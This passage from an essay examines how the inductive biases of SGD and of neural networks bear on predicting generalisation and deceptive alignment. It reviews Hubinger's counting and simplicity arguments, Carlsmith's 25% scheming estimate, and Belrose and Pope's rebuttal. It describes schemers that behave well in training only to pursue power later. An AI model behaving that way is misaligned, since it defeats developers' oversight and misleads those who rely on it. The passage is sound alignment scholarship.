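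| Object | Output of the ordinary model | Output of the diagonal network |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square (in the training set) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0.6 | 1 |
| Grey square ($c = 0$) | 0.2 | 0 |

Both models are perfectly accurate on objects like the training ones, and both go by colour when colour and shape conflict. They differ on grey objects, which the ordinary model classifies by shape. The diagonal network ignores shape, so it has no basis for classifying them.

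The preference for colour comes from the 2 in $x = (2c, s)$. If shape had the larger coefficient, both models would go by shape. Predicting which rule a model learns therefore requires knowing how strongly the inputs represent each feature, as well as the penalty. In a deep network that works from pixels, training partly determines the features, so one can't determine their strengths from the data alone.

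### What each kind of formula supplies

Accuracy on similar data is the easiest of the three to predict, because it is an average over many inputs and many solutions may have the same accuracy. A penalty can show that the solution has a small norm, and standard theorems then give a bound on the error. With a posterior, the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training set gives a bound. With a modified loss or a differential equation, someone must first solve for the trained network, or for summary quantities such as the overlaps in the limit of many inputs. All these methods require some information about the data, and a practitioner who has trained the network can measure its accuracy directly on held-out examples.

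Held-out examples are less useful for inputs unlike any that the developers have collected, so a formula would be more valuable there. It would also have to be more precise. For the single ReLU neuron with three training examples, the minimum norm was accurate to within 0.1%, yet it gave the wrong output on a new input. A posterior gives the probability of a particular response to a new input $x^*$ as

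$$P\big(f(x^*) = 1 \mid S\big) = \frac{1}{P(S)}\sum_{\substack{f \text{ fits } S\\ f(x^*)=1}} P(f) .$$

Evaluating this formula requires the prior probabilities of the candidate functions, and for most networks nobody can list the candidates. The kernel formula for very wide networks doesn't need such a list because it gives the output at any $x^*$ directly, but it applies only while the features stay fixed during training.

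A formula about functions can't determine a network's internal computation, since different weights can compute the same function. A formula about weights can provide more detail, as in the identity-learning task, where the entropic loss predicted how SGD would divide one function between the layers. In a larger network, researchers would still have to work out which algorithm the predicted weights carry out.

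Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks generalise differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ. If so, predicting a network's algorithm would also predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The reverse doesn't hold, because even a complete list of a network's outputs doesn't determine how it computes them.

### From weights to goals

Suppose we had a perfect formula, a density $p(w)$ that gave the probability of every setting of the weights at the end of training. The probability that training produces a network with some property $G$ would then be

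$$P(G) = \int_{W_G} p(w)\,dw ,$$

where $W_G$ is the set of weights that have the property. The density doesn't define this set. Two researchers who agree on $p$ but disagree about which networks count as honest will calculate different probabilities of honesty. A penalty has the same limitation, because one can't compare the best honest solution with the best dishonest one before deciding which weights belong in each group.

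For some properties, the set is easy to write down. In the linear example, a model classifies by colour when its output on a blue circle is positive, which means $2w_1 > w_2$. Nobody has a comparable inequality for honesty or for pursuing a goal.

In a review of sixteen papers on SGD's inductive biases, Quintin Pope identifies this translation as the main obstacle to using the neural tangent kernel in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The kernel's eigenvalues rank functions by how easily a network learns them. Slowly varying functions are easy to tell from rapidly varying ones, but it is hard to tell which functions would make a network deceptive or inclined to seek power.

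Pope thinks even noisy estimates of the kernel during training could be useful with a translation. He suggests looking for that translation in language models already trained on a lot of text, because training has probably reshaped their kernels to make meaningful behaviours easier to learn. The papers he reviews found that kernels adapt to the training labels, which suggests that a network acquires part of its inductive bias from the data. He therefore hopes for something like a "non-closed-form account of path-dependent inductive biases" instead of a fixed formula.

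### Why inductive bias matters for deceptive alignment

Hubinger has called understanding SGD's inductive biases one of the primary bottlenecks for inner alignment, the problem of making a model's learned goals match its training objective. His main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a different goal and behaves well in training only to pursue that goal later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "schemer" for a model that does this to gain power for itself or other AIs.

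A schemer and a model with the intended goal could behave identically throughout training. Both would then fit the training data equally well, and inductive bias alone would determine which one training produced, as it does for colour and shape.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a common argument about such cases. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Hubinger applies this to models that fully understand what their developers want. Such a model could have the intended objective built in, or a pointer to the part of its knowledge that describes the objective. It could also have almost any long-term goal, provided it works out that behaving well in training will serve that goal. There are far more long-term goals that would lead to good behaviour in training than there are correct objectives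 or correct pointers.

Hubinger also gives a version based on simplicity. He treats a model as knowledge about the world, a procedure for finding plans, and an objective. He assumes that all the candidates need about the same knowledge and procedure, so they differ only in the objective. Describing the intended objective takes more bits as the task becomes more complex, while a schemer's goal can stay simple. If the intended objective took 30 bits and the schemer's goal 10, a prior proportional to $2^{-K}$ would favour the schemer by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million.

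This reasoning assumes that training ends at much the same solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards that view, partly because Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling gave roughly the same results on small classification tasks. He also cites contrary evidence, including copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data.

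If the path does matter, he expects SGD to favour whichever change improves performance fastest. Early in training, a model might have learned crude proxies for the intended objective. Correcting them would take many steps, each with a smaller benefit than the last, whereas a single simple change might extend them into long-term goals. A model with such goals that understood its training would immediately behave as well as it knew how. Good behaviour would then no longer depend on which goal the model had, so SGD would do little to correct the goal.

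Carlsmith questions whether SGD could make that change in small steps that each improve performance. He also points out that the goal might keep drifting afterwards. A schemer would then have less reason to protect its goal by behaving well in training.

### Speed, simplicity and Carlsmith's 25%

A schemer has to do extra reasoning to get from its goal to good behaviour in training, so a bias towards fast computation would make training less likely to produce one. Hubinger accepts this but thinks such a bias would be weak in competitive systems. His evidence is an experiment on translation models in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the highest test loss. But the smallest network that fits the data need not use the fastest algorithm, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about speed.

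Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do counts against it substantially more than its simpler goal counts in its favor. Schemers and non-schemers alike need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer can be simpler only in how it points to a concept and uses it as a goal. If a model has a million concepts, a label for any one of them needs at most 20 bits. That is tiny compared with the size of a network, but under a prior proportional to $2^{-K}$, saving 20 bits again multiplies the odds by about a million.

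Carlsmith's own case for concern relies less on exact counting. He thinks many goals could lead a model to scheme and still perform well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training works against it. He estimates a roughly 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. He calls the figure subjective and thinks shorter tasks or more adversarial training early on might lower it.

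### What the count leaves out

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

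$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

Almost all functions that fit the training problems give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. Trained networks generalise even though they can also represent these bad functions.

The missing quantity is the probability of each function. For a class $A$ of functions that fit the training set $S$,

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{\text{number of functions in } A \times \text{their average prior probability}}{P(S)} .$$

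A count gives only the first factor. A million functions with a prior probability of $10^{-12}$ each have a total probability of $10^{-6}$, far less than one function with a prior probability of 0.01. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when nothing is known to favour one. The principle's result depends on how one divides the possibilities, and they see no good reason to apply it to the goals of AI systems.

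In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes defends counting implementations instead. A 100-bit program in a 1,000-bit memory leaves 900 bits that can take any value, so $2^{900}$ settings of the memory run the same program. Simple functions therefore have many more implementations than complex ones. This count predicts that networks will generalise, so the addition example is no objection to it. But Byrnes thinks it still favours schemers, because a description that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness as the goal.

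Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. The reply was that any probability over a finite set is a count multiplied by weights, and that under every reasonable weighting most of the probability still falls on goals that people don't want. The disagreement is then about the weights. Belrose replied that there was no mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming, and that results about idealised programs need not apply to gradient descent. Hubinger himself says that the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood, and that he doesn't know whether the bias towards deception is 10 bits (about a thousand to one) or 10,000 bits.

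Belrose and Pope also object that, by the logic of the simplicity argument, SGD should prefer a network that fits the training set and outputs a constant everywhere else, since a constant is simpler than addition. That comparison fails if simplicity means description length. Such a network has to distinguish the 992 training problems from the rest of the 100 million, which generally takes about 18,000 bits. A program for addition is much shorter. Their stronger objection is that there are many notions of simplicity, and nobody has shown that SGD follows the one in the argument.

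They themselves think the inductive bias works against scheming. They describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which could not easily carry out long chains of reasoning. They also cite the bias towards functions that change slowly with the input, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply at subtle signs that it could escape. But the clearest results on this bias come from networks whose features stay fixed. A network that learns features might turn a subtle cue into a large internal difference, and a sharp response to the cue would then no longer count as a rapidly varying function.

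Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument doesn't by itself justify such a low figure, because it leaves the prior unknown. Their figure, like Carlsmith's 25%, is a judgement, not the output of a formula.

The two sides also disagree about what a goal is. Hubinger's simplified model keeps the objective separate from the machinery that pursues it, although he doesn't expect real networks to separate them so cleanly. Belrose and Pope regard goals as descriptions of behaviour, so there is no separate set of goals to count. On their view $W_G$ would be a set of functions, which makes the translation problem easier but doesn't solve the prediction problem, since they acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

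An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, raised in the comments, shows how much the data can contribute. They trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, even though many other rules would still have fit the data. Byrnes answers that varied data can't rule out a capable schemer, because it would behave correctly in every training episode. He agrees that the game-playing agent was far from capable of scheming.

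### When the simpler solution is slightly worse

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that the free-energy formula can favour a simple solution over the intended one. This can happen without deception. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a heuristic that ignores the rare cases may be much simpler and only slightly less accurate. Compressing a finished model to run on phones or robots could make this worse, because it also gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

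Enough data would reverse a preference for the heuristic, but not for a schemer whose loss equals the aligned model's. If the schemer also had the lower learning coefficient, more data would increase the odds in its favour. Both conclusions assume that SGD behaves like the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' main evidence for this is the regression experiment by Carroll and colleagues, which involved neither language models nor human values.

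They also consider the objection that trial and error may be enough to align AI systems, as it has been to build them. They answer with the history of steam engines, which engineers developed largely by tinkering until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory necessary. The analogy is a reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that a theory of inductive bias is attainable or that this one is correct.

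A more direct test could build on the colour and shape example. Suppose a few training objects have conflicting colours and shapes, with labels that follow shape. The shape rule has a learning coefficient 5 higher than the colour rule, and each conflicting object adds 5 to the colour rule's loss. With 10,000 training objects, the free-energy formula predicts a switch from colour to shape at about nine conflicting objects, because $5\log 10{,}000 \approx 46$ and $46/5 \approx 9$. Researchers could set up a similar choice between two rules in a language model's fine-tuning data, estimate both coefficients in advance and check whether the model switches at the predicted point.
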